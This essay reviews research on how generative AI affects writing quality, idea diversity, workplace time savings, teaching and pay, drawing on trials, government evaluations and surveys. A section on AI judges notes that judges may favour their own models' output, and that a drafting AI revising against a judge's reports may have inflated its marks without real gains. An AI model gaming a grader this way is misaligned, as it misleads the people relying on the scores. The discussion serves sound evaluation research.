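Graders read one text at a time, so a good idea earns a good mark whether one writer had it or fifty did. Noy and Zhang had graders mark originality separately from writing and content, and report that ChatGPT raised originality marks about as much as the other two. But each grader saw at most 14 texts in a session, so they had little chance to notice when many writers made the same points.

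In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity But Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured both the quality of individual stories and the variety across them. They asked people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, and the weaker writers gained most. But those stories were also more alike. Jo and Raghavan's experiments with GPT-5 mini had similar results.

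*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens while people write, using logs from 1,291 sessions of an earlier online experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. In 462 sessions, the writer had no AI. In the others, a model based on GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused, and the experimenters had set it up to generate arguments either for or against social media.

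When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or global connections, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high. For a topic that 20% of people would have mentioned anyway, that means about 50% would mention it, not 80%. Even in the parts that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

These ratios probably overstate the influence of the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had typed. Someone already writing about loneliness would get more suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups gives better evidence, because the writers didn't choose their assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without AI, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Both assisted groups also covered a narrower range of topics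 than the unaided writers. But most chatbots don't push one side of an argument this hard, and Bhat and colleagues say they chose an extreme case to make the process easier to see.

They also interviewed 19 people who used a similar assistant, and most felt fully in control. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People judged each suggestion by whether they agreed with it, and seldom considered whether they would have thought of it themselves. Reading the suggestions also took time. People with AI got about 31% of their text from accepted suggestions but spent only about 7.5% less time on the essay.

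In the Bocconi experiment, Asirvatham and colleagues used text analysis to measure how far each student's main idea was from everyone else's, and found that ChatGPT on its own made no clear difference. An experiment at Middlebury College also found that AI did not make students' essays more alike. One reason for the Bocconi result may be that students without AI were already proposing the same obvious things, such as discounts and reunion events, so there was little variety to lose. Although the experiment had 1,053 students, the result is also less certain because the researchers assigned whole classes, and each group had only three or four.

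The reasoning game, by contrast, made students' ideas more varied, but texts with ideas further from everyone else's tended to get lower marks. So did texts that explained why a plan should work or when it would fail. In the university's own account, *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, Renda blames marking that is built around predefined answers. This also affects how to interpret ChatGPT's 0.86-point gain, since the rubric partly measured closeness to the expected answer.

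How alike AI texts are also depends on the model and the instructions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested ways to get more varied product ideas from AI. Telling the model to draft short ideas and then revise them to be more different from each other gave clearly more variety than the original GPT-4, but only somewhat more than GPT-4o. Telling it to make each idea bolder had the opposite effect. Many products ended up with a scent, a change that can make one idea seem bolder while making the whole set more alike.

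### When an AI does the marking

Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI models as judges. At Bocconi, researchers had GPT-5 score the coherence of each text's logic 30 times (31,590 marks in all) and averaged the results. ChatGPT raised these coherence scores by about 0.45 SD. Averaging reduces random variation in the marks, but it doesn't correct a bias that affects all 30. GPT-5 may favour the kind of text that GPT-4o writes, since both are OpenAI models, so the coherence result is less reliable than the human graders' marks. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that found AI judges can favour longer answers and their own output.

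Koike-Akino and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories compared an AI judge with a patent attorney. Various AI systems, mostly built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and one experienced human drafter wrote patent applications. The judge marked each draft from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and the attorney independently marked 22 of them.

| Criterion | AI mark minus attorney's mark | Correlation with attorney |
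|---|---|---|
| Quality of figures | +2.61 | 0.83 |
| How fully the invention is described | +3.41 | 0.62 |
| Readiness to file | +1.57 | 0.21 |
| Strength of the legal claims | +0.06 | 0.10 |
| Ability to withstand examination | +1.58 | 0.04 |
| Overall | +1.85 | 0.72 |

On figures, the judge gave much higher marks than the attorney did but ranked the drafts in a similar order. On legal claims, its average mark was nearly the same as the attorney's, but its marks did almost nothing to separate strong drafts from weak ones. These correlations are rough because they come from only 22 drafts and one attorney, whose own marks would include some error, as those of Noy and Zhang's graders did.

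The judge also gave most of the AI systems higher marks than it gave the human drafter, especially for the figures and the description, the two criteria on which it was most generous compared with the attorney. This would be a serious problem if the judge was more generous to AI drafts than to human ones, but the experiment didn't test that. If professionals would give unaided texts 4 out of 10 and AI-assisted texts 5, a judge that adds 1.85 to every text still finds a gain of 1 point. A judge that adds 1.85 to the assisted texts but only 0.85 to the others finds a gain of 2.

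The risk grows when writers can see the judge's comments. In the patent study, the cheapest setting of the drafting AI raised its average mark from 5.43 to 6.71 over four rounds of revision guided by the judge's reports, compared with 6.33 when it revised without them. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn that a higher mark doesn't establish that an expert would see an improvement, because the drafts may only have moved towards what the judge scores highly. To rule this out, researchers would need professionals to mark a sample of texts written with and without AI, and then check whether the judge's marks differed from theirs by the same amount for both groups.

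## Trials and activity records from workplaces and schools

Ordinary work is harder to divide into separate tasks than the work in an experiment, where one person might write a press release from start to finish. People answer an email in the middle of a report, pass a half-finished document to a colleague and fill a spare ten minutes with the next job. To see what a chatbot changes in a real week, researchers usually give an AI assistant to some of an organisation's staff and compare how they and their colleagues without it spend their time over several months.

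Time savings are hard to track in workplaces and schools, partly because people may do a task more often once it takes less time. Suppose someone spends an hour a day writing ten emails, and an assistant cuts the time for each from six minutes to four. If they still write ten, they spend 40 minutes. If they now write fifteen, they still spend an hour, so a record of their email time shows no saving, and their colleagues have five more emails to read.

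### A lottery for Copilot licences

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Outlook (email), Word, Teams (video meetings) and other office programs. The trial ran from September 2023 to October 2024 and included 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time, and those that joined the trial agreed to give out at least 50 of them by lottery. Workers who lost the lottery formed the control group, and the researchers followed both groups for up to 24 weeks.

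Microsoft's software already logs when people open emails, join meetings and edit documents, so participants didn't have to estimate their own time. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

| Weekly measure | Average before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
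| Hours on email outside the usual working day | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Hours in scheduled Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hours in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

Only the two email rows show changes that chance is unlikely to explain. The saving of 1.3 hours is 11% of email time, or about 3% of a 40-hour week. The better-known figure of 3.6 hours, or 31%, is for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. Dillon and colleagues calculate it by dividing the difference in email time between the groups by the difference in their rates of regular use, which works out at about 36 percentage points. The correction for low use in Noy and Zhang's experiment is similar.

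That division attributes the whole saving to regular users, but about 90% of those who won a licence used it at least once. If the occasional users, roughly 54% of the group, each saved half an hour a week, that would account for 0.27 of the 1.29 hours, and the regular users' saving would fall to about 2.8 hours. The 1.29-hour average for the whole group doesn't require an assumption about how the saving was divided.

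### What the logs count as email time

The software can't detect whether someone is thinking about an email, so the researchers defined email time by when people open emails. A session starts when a person opens an email and continues until they go 15 minutes without opening another. Shorter gaps count as email time, even if the person was doing something else. Copilot can summarise long threads, and people with access to it opened about 7 fewer emails a week, or 21 fewer among regular users. Opening fewer emails leaves longer gaps, and gaps that reach 15 minutes drop out of the total even if the person isn't working any faster. The true saving may therefore be smaller than 1.3 hours. People replied to about as many threads as before, so they didn't save time by neglecting their email.

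A similar problem affects what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, which rose by 1.4 hours a week across everyone offered Copilot. They define it as any stretch of at least 30 minutes in the working day without activity in Outlook, so an hour in a meeting counts if the worker doesn't use Outlook during it.

Their measure of document speed differs even more from Noy and Zhang's timing of tasks. It runs from the first edit until people have made 90% of the edits, including nights and weekends, so the average document took 187 hours, or nearly eight days. With Copilot, people finished documents with several authors 42 hours (14%) sooner. Documents with one author took as long as before, although the timed experiments found large savings for people writing alone. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot helped people keep up with their colleagues' edits. This is possible, but regular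 Word users led a shared document only about once every seven weeks, so there were few shared documents to measure.

### Where the email hours went

About 18 of the 77 minutes saved on email came from outside the usual working day, so some people apparently gained a little free time. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs how people used the other hour. Time in meetings and in Word barely changed, and people didn't finish more documents. They may have spent the hour on spreadsheets, phone calls, thinking or breaks. The researchers also couldn't see the content of anyone's work, so they don't know whether the emails got better or worse.

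Dillon and colleagues argue that workers changed the parts of their work they could change alone. Workers can reorganise their inboxes themselves, but shortening a weekly meeting needs everyone's agreement, and for the median worker only about 12% of close colleagues had a Copilot licence. They found no clear evidence of larger changes among workers with more licensed colleagues. But even in that half of the sample, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot, so the trial couldn't test what happens when a whole team has it.

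Licence holders used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average, but firm averages ranged from 6% to 75%. The firm someone worked for predicted their use much better than their earlier work habits did. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the trial, most firms kept their highest-priority staff out of it because half the participants would not get Copilot. The results therefore describe an early version of Copilot, used mostly by staff whom their employers considered a lower priority for getting it.

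### Asking civil servants how much time they saved

The British government ran a larger trial of Copilot but did not assign licences at random. Its central technology team gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

The Government Digital Service's estimate that Copilot saved staff 26 minutes a day comes from a survey with no comparison group. Staff picked a range, from under 5 minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts used the middle of each range, or 60 minutes for the top one. The 7,115 people who replied were about 36% of licence holders and were probably keener than the rest, since only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while about 20% of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If those who didn't reply saved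 nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes. The Government Digital Service scaled the 26 minutes up to 13 working days a year, but says it couldn't identify how people spent the time they saved.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) added a comparison group. In early 2025 the department surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it about how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks. The evaluation reports that Copilot saved users an average of 19 minutes a day.

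That appears to be the average for one kind of task. The estimated savings on the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searching for information, and they average 19 minutes and total 155. Someone who did all eight every day would save more than two and a half hours, yet only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. The estimates also include 19 minutes a day saved on scheduling meetings, but another department found that Copilot wasted time on that task.

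The size of the saving also depends heavily on one adjustment. People got licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, so users differed from non-users before the trial began. The raw difference between the groups was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health raised it to 11 or 12 minutes, and also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19. The department attributes this last increase to keen people spending longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving. But people reported their earlier interest only after using Copilot for months, and a good experience could have affected their memory. Since one adjustment changed the estimate this much, differences that the survey didn't cover could also change it substantially.

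Among users who said they saved time, 89% said they put some of it into other work, and around 60% said they used some to improve their work or plan ahead. These reports fit the multi-firm logs, where email time fell without any visible rise in finished documents.

### Timing civil servants at work

In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade collected diaries and then watched people work. For a week in November 2024, 300 licence holders, most of them volunteers, recorded each use of Copilot, how long the task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot.

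The analysts then made a useful correction by counting the time taken as a loss if someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, if a person spends 20 minutes generating a picture for a slide and guesses that drawing it by hand would have taken 90, the raw saving is 70 minutes. But if they wouldn't have made the picture without Copilot, the corrected figure is a loss of 20 minutes.

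This correction turned an average saving of 1.5 hours on images into a loss of half an hour. It cut the saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5, and on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, because people mostly used those drafts and would have had to write the documents anyway. The correction counts new tasks as worthless, though a picture or an extra summary may be worth something.

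Analysts also watched 11 people do short fictional tasks, some with Copilot and some without. A colleague scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which had involved Copilot.

| Task | Minutes, with / without Copilot | Accuracy, with / without | Quality, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12.6 / 41.6 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7.5 / 7.7 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
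| Making a slide | 10.8 / 18.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Each figure is an average of two or three people, so one slow reader could explain much of the gap in the first row. Copilot users finished the slide almost eight minutes sooner, but their slides were far less accurate.

The Department for Business and Trade overstated how well the sessions matched the diaries when it concluded that the two showed similar trends and that people's own estimates were therefore probably not far off. People reported in the diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but in the sessions the work took longer with it. The reported saving on an email was 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, which is longer than the whole email took in the sessions. The measured saving was 13 seconds. The department was more cautious about productivity, finding no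 robust evidence that saved time was raising it, though it had collected little data on the question.

### Planning lessons with ChatGPT

A school trial in England combined random assignment with diaries. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) followed 259 teachers in 68 schools who taught science to pupils aged 11 to 13, for ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. Half the schools asked their teachers to plan with ChatGPT and gave them an online guide to it. The other half agreed to plan without any generative AI. The trial randomised whole schools rather than individual teachers because teachers in the same school share materials, and one with ChatGPT could easily pass worksheets to a colleague without it.

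Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week planning for these classes, and the others spent 81.5. The difference is 25.3 minutes, a time saving of 31% or a speed ratio of 1.45. A panel of teachers compared samples of the materials. *Practical considerations for using ChatGPT in your lesson preparation*, a poster from NFER, the research foundation that ran the evaluation, reports no evidence of a difference in quality.

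The size of the saving is puzzling, though. According to the education magazine Tes, teachers used ChatGPT for only a third of these lessons, and most often for one activity within the lesson. If all lessons take equally long to plan, that third would normally take about 27 minutes a week. Saving 25 minutes would mean cutting more than 90% of the planning time for those lessons, even though ChatGPT usually helped with only one part of each.

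Several things could explain this. Teachers may have used ChatGPT for the lessons that take longest to plan, or the guide may have taught them to plan more efficiently in general. They also recorded their own time in diaries and knew that the trial was about saving time, so they may have under-reported some of it. And because the trial randomly assigned 68 schools rather than 259 individual teachers, the two groups could have differed somewhat from the start. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide* correctly attributes the saving to ChatGPT and the guide together, since the trial can't separate their effects. The Hg Foundation, a charity, paid for the guide and helped commission the trial.

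### Students of teachers who use AI

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, released by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth in June 2026, measured how giving teachers an AI assistant affected their students, which panel ratings of worksheets don't measure. The randomised experiment took place in a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. For ten weeks, some teachers had an assistant that used GPT-4o and followed the national curriculum, while others carried on as usual. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools.

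Students whose teachers had the assistant rated their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 SD, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The drop was larger where teachers had already been heavy users of AI. Average results on standardised exams didn't change.

The results were worse under weaker teachers, meaning those whose students had lower marks before the experiment. According to *Efficient ≠ Good*, a sceptical commentary on the study by the education researcher Kirschner, these students' exam results fell by 0.129 SD and their confidence by 0.183 SD. Under stronger teachers there was no reliable effect, and perhaps a small gain.

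About two thirds of teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and the median conversation contained two prompts. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the output as a draft and weaker ones hand it out unchanged. Weak writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment gained by submitting ChatGPT's text unchanged, but a teacher who delegates lecture notes may skip the preparation that would help them explain the topic.

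Nobody observed the classrooms or examined the materials, so this explanation is untested. The finding about weaker teachers is also less certain than the average. The trial randomly assigned teachers, not students, so the comparison rests on only some of the 193 teachers, and dividing a sample in several ways will sometimes show harm in one subgroup by chance. Kirschner notes that many students scored near the top of the exams, which leaves less room for differences to show.

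Teachers in the Turkish control group could still use other AI tools, while those in the English control group agreed to use none. The Turkish experiment therefore compares one assistant with whatever teachers were already doing, and Sungu thinks it may understate the risk. Sungu uses AI to make games and polls for teaching, but told the education news outlet The Hechinger Report that "It’s not a time saver", because correcting the examples and numbers takes as much time as the AI saves. FutureEd republished the column as *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*.

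### Checking and repairing AI output

Office workers also spend time correcting AI output. In December and January, the Work AI Institute, whose sponsor Glean sells AI software to companies, surveyed 6,000 people who work with computers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Respondents said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*.

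It isn't clear whether people had already subtracted the time spent checking when they gave the 11 hours. If they hadn't, fewer than five hours are left. Glean also has an interest in the result, because its product finds a company's internal information and one of the institute's explanations for the wasted time is that workers have to gather the right files for the AI.

How much time people spend checking Copilot's work depends on the task. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, which the department ran itself, people reported spending less time checking in 51% of cases where Copilot wrote an email, but more time in 30% of cases where it made slides. A user at the Department for Work and Pensions had to go back over Copilot's results for relevance and thought it would have been better to do the job by hand from the start.

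If a writer doesn't check AI-generated text, a colleague may have to. People have started to use the word "workslop" for AI-generated text or slides that look finished but leave the reader to work out what they mean or correct them. Suppose a manager saves 10 minutes by sending an unedited AI memo to five people, and each needs three extra minutes to understand it. The organisation has lost five minutes, but a study that times only the manager records a saving of 10.

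In the Work AI Institute's survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. Its report describes a junior software engineer who pasted in thousands of lines of AI-generated code before going to bed. Part of it was broken, and a senior engineer who was already behind on a deadline had to fix it. This is a single anecdote about code, and the survey covered the work people send, not how long others spend repairing it. AI use may also save colleagues time. One Copilot user at the Department for Work and Pensions thought it had done so because there was less need to ask them for help. To measure either effect, a trial would have to record colleagues' time as well as the user's.

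### Activity logs without a lottery

Some companies that monitor employees' computers have used their logs, which are much like Microsoft's, to measure AI's effects. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) describes a report by one of them, ActivTrak. The report compared 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before they started using AI with the 180 days after. Time on email rose by 104% and time on chat and messaging by 145%, while the average stretch of focused work got 9% shorter. ActivTrak concluded that "AI does not reduce workloads".

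ActivTrak's finding is close to the opposite of what Dillon and colleagues found, and the Dillon result is more credible because a lottery decided who got the AI. People may start using AI when they change jobs, join a busy project or fall behind, all of which would raise their email time anyway. Without a control group, ActivTrak can't separate these causes from the effect of the AI.

The increases it reports are also hard to believe as an effect of AI. Time spent reportedly rose by at least 27% in every category of work. If those categories cover most of the day, an eight-hour day would have grown to more than ten hours. It seems more likely that the software recorded less of people's work in the earlier period, or that many people were new or working less then.

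More modest versions of ActivTrak's claim are plausible. Burleigh also mentions a University of California, Berkeley study in which workers who got faster with AI took on a wider range of tasks and spent their natural breaks prompting it. That would explain why people could save time on each task and still feel busier.

Comparing users with non-users over the same months avoids the problem of changing seasons and workloads, but people still choose whether to use AI. The multi-firm trial by Dillon and colleagues shows how this can mislead, because it had records from before anyone got a licence. Among the lottery winners, those who went on to use Copilot most had already been reading fewer emails and spending longer in Teams meetings. The share of weeks in which people used Copilot was about 3 percentage points lower for every 100 extra emails they had read per week before the trial. An analyst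 who compared heavy users with light ones after the trial could have credited Copilot with reducing the email people read, when the difference existed before they had it.

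## Surveys that ask workers how much time they save

Trials and activity logs cover only the organisations that agreed to take part, so economists survey workers to estimate how much time AI saves across a whole workforce. Surveys are cheap, and they reach people in small firms and in jobs that no experiment has covered. But most questions cover AI at work in general, so the answers combine time saved on emails and reports with time saved on spreadsheets and code. Workers also have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and the results depend on how researchers phrase the question and analyse the replies.

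### Extra hours without AI

The main American figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming drew about 5,000 people per round from a commercial panel of 15 million members (*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*). The panel isn't a random sample of Americans, so they invited a mix of people that resembled the population and weighted the answers to match official figures on age, education, income and occupation. Even so, people who join online panels may use AI more than others of the same age in the same job.

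Respondents report how many hours they worked in the past week and whether they used generative AI for their job. Those who used it estimate how many more hours they would have needed to complete "the same amount of work" without it, choosing from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. The economists divide the extra hours by the hours worked, so two extra hours in a 40-hour week count as a 5% saving. The national figure is the total hours saved as a share of all hours worked, with people who didn't use AI counted as saving none.

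The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports that in November 2024, 33% of users estimated that AI saved them an hour or less a week, 26% two hours, 20% three and just over 20% four or more. The average saving was 5.4% of working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

The top bracket has no upper limit, so the average depends partly on the number analysts assign to it. Counting the lowest answers as one hour and the highest as four gives a mean of 2.3 hours. If the people in the top bracket actually saved eight hours on average, the mean would be 3.1. The missing limit matters more as AI improves, because someone who hands over two days' work ticks the same box as someone who saves five hours. The lowest answer is less than one extra hour, so people whom AI slowed down cannot report it.

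### More users, about the same saving each

Workers reported that generative AI saved 1.4% of all working hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online database. For managers, the figure was 3.5% in early 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers used AI for their job in a given week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* If those users account for the whole 2.17% and work about as many hours as non-users, they save an average of 5.5% of their hours (2.17/0.392), or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

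Users reported about the same saving in November 2024. Most of the rise in the national figure comes from the growing number of users, who made up only 28.2% of workers in the third quarter of 2024. The saving per user barely moved while the models got much better, which may be because recent adopters use AI more lightly and pull the average down. The top bracket may also keep larger gains among heavy users from showing up.

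The economists also ask how long people spend using AI, which came to 6.3% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026. If the same work would have taken another 2.2% of working hours without AI, its speed ratio is (6.3 + 2.2)/6.3, or about 1.35, a time saving of 26%. The St. Louis Fed made a similar estimate for 2024 and noted that it agreed with the average from several experiments. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also report their time with AI in ranges. The 2024 answers were consistent with AI assisting anywhere from 1.3% to 5.4% of working hours, so with 1.4% of hours saved, the speed ratio could have been anywhere from 1.26 to 2.1.

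The order of the questions also affects the answers. Bick and colleagues used to ask whether people had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some respondents to be asked about use first, with not having heard of AI as one possible reason for not using it. In this group 88.4% were counted as having heard of it, compared with 79.6% under the old order, and more people reported using it. Bick and colleagues suggest that some people may have denied knowing about AI to avoid further questions.

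They then reweighted the 2024 answers, which raised reported use by five or six percentage points. At a saving of 5.5% per user, these extra users would add about 0.3 points to the national figure. Without a correction, a change in question order could therefore have been mistaken for more than a third of the growth since 2024.

### Danish pay and hours records

If AI saves people two hours a week, they might earn more or work less. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, checked this in Denmark, where the national statistics office can link survey answers to monthly pay records. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including office clerks, journalists, lawyers, marketers, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 answered. To test whether keen users were more likely to respond, they randomly varied the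 prize in a draw for participants, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. More people answered when the prize was bigger, but the share who used chatbots hardly changed, which suggests that keen users were not much more likely to respond.

Users who said that chatbots saved them time had to think back to the days when they used one. They could choose an average saving of less than 15 minutes, between 15 minutes and an hour, or more than an hour. Humlum and Vestergaard counted these answers as 7.5, 37.5 and 90 minutes of an eight-hour day, then adjusted for how often each person used a chatbot. These are the shares of total working time that result:

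| How often the person uses a chatbot | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to an hour | Over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1.6% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Weekly | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Monthly | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| A few times | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Danish users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketers. This is lower than the American average of 5.5%, partly because the Danish average includes everyone who had ever used a chatbot at work, while the American one includes only those who had used AI in the past week.

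Humlum and Vestergaard then compared the earnings of users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, depending on whether their employer encouraged chatbot use, but they already had that lead before the release. Once they subtracted it, the estimated effect on earnings was close to zero, as was the effect on recorded hours. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after the release.

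### Why reported savings don't reach pay or hours

The savings may be too small to detect. If users save 3% of their time and employers pass on half of it as higher pay, earnings rise by 1.5%, which the study cannot rule out. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found no change in earnings among people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use. Recorded hours are a weak test of time savings, because someone with a 37-hour contract who finishes a report early usually starts on something else, and the employer still records 37 hours.

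People may fill the time they save with other work. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers what they expected to do if a chatbot saved them time. Among users who reported saving time, 85% chose other tasks and fewer than 10% chose breaks. The paper presents these answers as what people do with the time they save, but expectations are weaker evidence, and some employees may be reluctant to choose longer breaks.

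Some of the new work comes from AI itself. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new kinds of tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote them. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure people used AI ethically and legally. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly from dealing with students who used one. The American method counts every non-user as saving zero time, so it misses this extra work.

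Pay may also be slow to respond to time savings. Most Danish teachers' pay comes from central agreements, which leave little room to reward someone who plans lessons faster. That can't be the whole explanation, because software developers and marketers, whose pay is much more open to individual negotiation, saw no pay gains either. Their employers may not know about the savings, and the St. Louis Fed points out that workers in that position may use the time to rest on the job. Others may be content with easier work at the same pay.

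Two years could also be too short, because firms often take much longer to reorganise around a new technology. The Danish records end in December 2024, so they can't show the effects of the stronger models released since. By then, chatbot users were already more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but there were too few of these users to raise the average.

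Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, as people have done in experiments that compare reported with clocked time. The pay records can't show whether they do, because earnings would stay the same whether workers imagined the 3% saving or really made it and used the time for other tasks.

### Seventeen minutes or six hours for teachers

For Danish teachers, a saving of 0.7% is about 17 minutes in a 40-hour week. *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, reports that American teachers who use AI at least weekly save 5.9 hours a week, about 20 times as much. Gallup surveyed 2,232 public school teachers from a nationally representative panel in March and April 2025. Much of the gap comes from which teachers are included in the average and how the survey let them answer.

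Gallup asked teachers who used AI weekly how many hours it saves or adds to their workload each week. They could therefore report a loss, which the American question for all workers didn't allow. The average saving of 5.9 hours covers only these weekly users, who were 32% of teachers, while the Danish average includes teachers who had tried a chatbot a few times. If the other American teachers saved no time, the average across all teachers would be 1.9 hours. If the 28% who used AI less often all saved the 2.9 hours a week that monthly users reported, the average would be 2.7 hours.

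The Danish scale also has a low ceiling. Humlum and Vestergaard treat weekly use as one day in five, so a Danish teacher who used a chatbot weekly and chose the top bracket counts as saving 90 minutes a week. An American teacher who used AI on two or three days could report any number of hours. Gallup also counted more kinds of software, including adaptive learning systems, which adjust lessons to each student.

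The 5.9 hours may still be inaccurate. Monthly users reported saving 2.9 hours a week, or more than 12 hours a month, which is a lot for tools they use only once or a few times in that month. Gallup describes the savings as a dividend for teachers who invest time in learning to use AI, since frequent users report saving more. But teachers who find AI helpful have a reason to use it more often, so this pattern would appear even if practice made no difference.

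Gallup's headline, that AI saves teachers six weeks a year, also depends on the length of a working week. Saving 5.9 hours a week over a 36-week school year comes to about 212 hours, or six 35-hour weeks. Teachers told Gallup they work 50 hours a week on average, which would make the saving just over four weeks.

### Speed and value in the same survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, a time saving of 67%. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave lower estimates, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. Speed estimates tend to be higher because people also use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not worth much.

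METR worded the value question in three ways. It asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to be roughly equivalent, so someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the third. The answers to these two questions often didn't match. Most people have probably never thought about their work in these terms, and different wordings prompt different guesses.

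Who took part can affect the size of the numbers, but it can't explain the gap between speed and value, because the same people answered every question. METR found participants through GitHub (a website where programmers share code), academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. This is a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach, and those who think a lot about AI were probably more likely to answer. Half the participants regularly used Claude Code, an AI tool for programming, so a threefold speed-up in this group isn't an estimate for technical workers in general, let alone for people who write reports.

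METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of its earlier experiment in which programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

The participants' median estimate of the value gain for March 2026 was 2 times. On the same question, they put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. They gave all three figures in one sitting, and the 2025 figure relied on their memory of a year earlier. The American series is better evidence of change over time because its economists asked about the past week in every quarter. METR hopes to survey the same people again so that it can compare their predictions with what they later report.

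## Whether people know how much time AI saves them

To check people's survey estimates of the time AI saves them, researchers need a record of how long the same kind of work took. They have collected both estimates and records for small everyday tasks, in a large sample, and for a few hundred long programming tasks. In both cases, people thought AI saved them far more time than it did.

### Expected and actual savings on short tasks

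Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 American adults on Prolific. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before they collected data. The chatbot was GPT-4o, and there were 12 small tasks, each with an easy and a harder version. The easy versions included adding 27 and 56 and writing a one-sentence review of a water bottle, while the harder ones included adding seven numbers and writing five sentences about the bottle. Even the harder versions took less than five minutes unaided.

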